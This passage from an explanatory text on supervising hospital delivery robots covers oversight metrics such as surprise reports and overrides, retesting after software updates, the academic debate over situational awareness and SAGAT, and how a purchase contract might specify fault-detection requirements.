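| Surprise reports, from a button marked "I didn't expect that" | The robots are doing things the display did not lead supervisors to expect | People stop pressing the button if nobody acts on the reports |
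| Overrides, when a supervisor stops or redirects a robot | The robots are choosing badly, or supervisors distrust them | A fall to zero may mean that supervisors have stopped checking |
| Questions without an answer and notices nobody opened | There are too many messages, or they are hard to see | Opening a notice doesn't prove that anyone read it |

Small changes in these counts are often due to chance. If supervisors normally report two surprises a week, they will report four or more in about 14% of weeks even if nothing has changed. They will report six or more in less than 2% of weeks, so a count that high is a good reason to investigate.

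The surprise button is the most valuable of the three because it records a wrong belief directly. Each press should also save the robot's records and the screen log.

A good test result may not hold after a software update. The update may change a mode rule, a label or the order of messages, and supervisors will still expect the old behaviour. After every update, engineers should repeat the paper comparison of modes, then rerun the planted faults that the update could affect.

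A short retest reliably detects only large problems. Five trials have a 97% chance of producing at least one miss if an update makes supervisors miss half of all mode changes, but only a 41% chance if it raises the miss rate to 10%. After a major change to the display or the modes, the hospital needs to repeat the full trial.

### Does situational awareness explain anything?

Some researchers think testers should stop trying to measure awareness. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that "complacency", the term the NTSB used about the Tempe operator, is a commonsense label that researchers have mistaken for a scientific explanation. Such labels replace one broad term with another, nobody can prove them wrong, and people apply them to situations they were never meant for. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than infer what is in their minds.

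Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, summarise how this criticism applies to awareness. An investigator attributes an error to a lack of awareness, but the only evidence for the lack of awareness is the error itself.

*The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) also criticizes the term for relying on hindsight. After an accident, an investigator can always find some fact that the operator did not know. Calling this a "loss of situation awareness" only compares what the operator knew then with what the investigator knows now. The label can also have serious consequences, as in a criminal case Dekker describes in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in causing two deaths.

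Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the earlier criticism in 2008. They point to many experiments that measured awareness through behaviour, physiological signals and ratings. In their view, awareness is distinct from performance, and claims about it can be proved false. Endsley also denies that the concept of awareness implies blame, and uses the concept to find faults in a system's design. Salmon, Walker and Stanton take a third position in *Broken components versus broken systems*, where they argue that systems, rather than people, lose awareness. Robot 7's case fits this view well, because neither the supervisor nor the robot had all the facts.

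SAGAT avoids the circular argument because the tester asks the questions before anyone knows how the shift will turn out, then compares the answers with a record. A supervisor can therefore score badly on a shift when nothing goes wrong. Claims that awareness improves performance can also prove false, and the average correlation of 0.26 shows that they often do.

Dekker's objection still applies to accident investigations, because nobody paused the task to question the operator. Investigators therefore have another reason to describe what the display showed instead of writing that the operator lost awareness.

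### Signing off a system

Someone approving the hospital's fleet can leave this dispute unsettled and test whether supervisors notice a planted fault in time. This test measures performance, as Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to do. SAGAT and interviews can then help explain why supervisors missed faults.

The purchase contract should therefore name each fault, the time limit for noticing it, the highest acceptable miss rate and the number of supervisors in the trial, rather than require "good situational awareness". The sign-off might read: "Twelve supervisors each faced every fault three times, using display version 5.1. They noticed every fault within its time limit, but the true miss rate for each fault could still be about 10%."

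If 10% is too high for the silent mode change, the hospital could pay for hundreds more trials. It would probably do better to change the robot so that only a supervisor's command can release it from Held, because the porter's safety would then no longer depend on somebody noticing a label. The hospital could test that rule in software.
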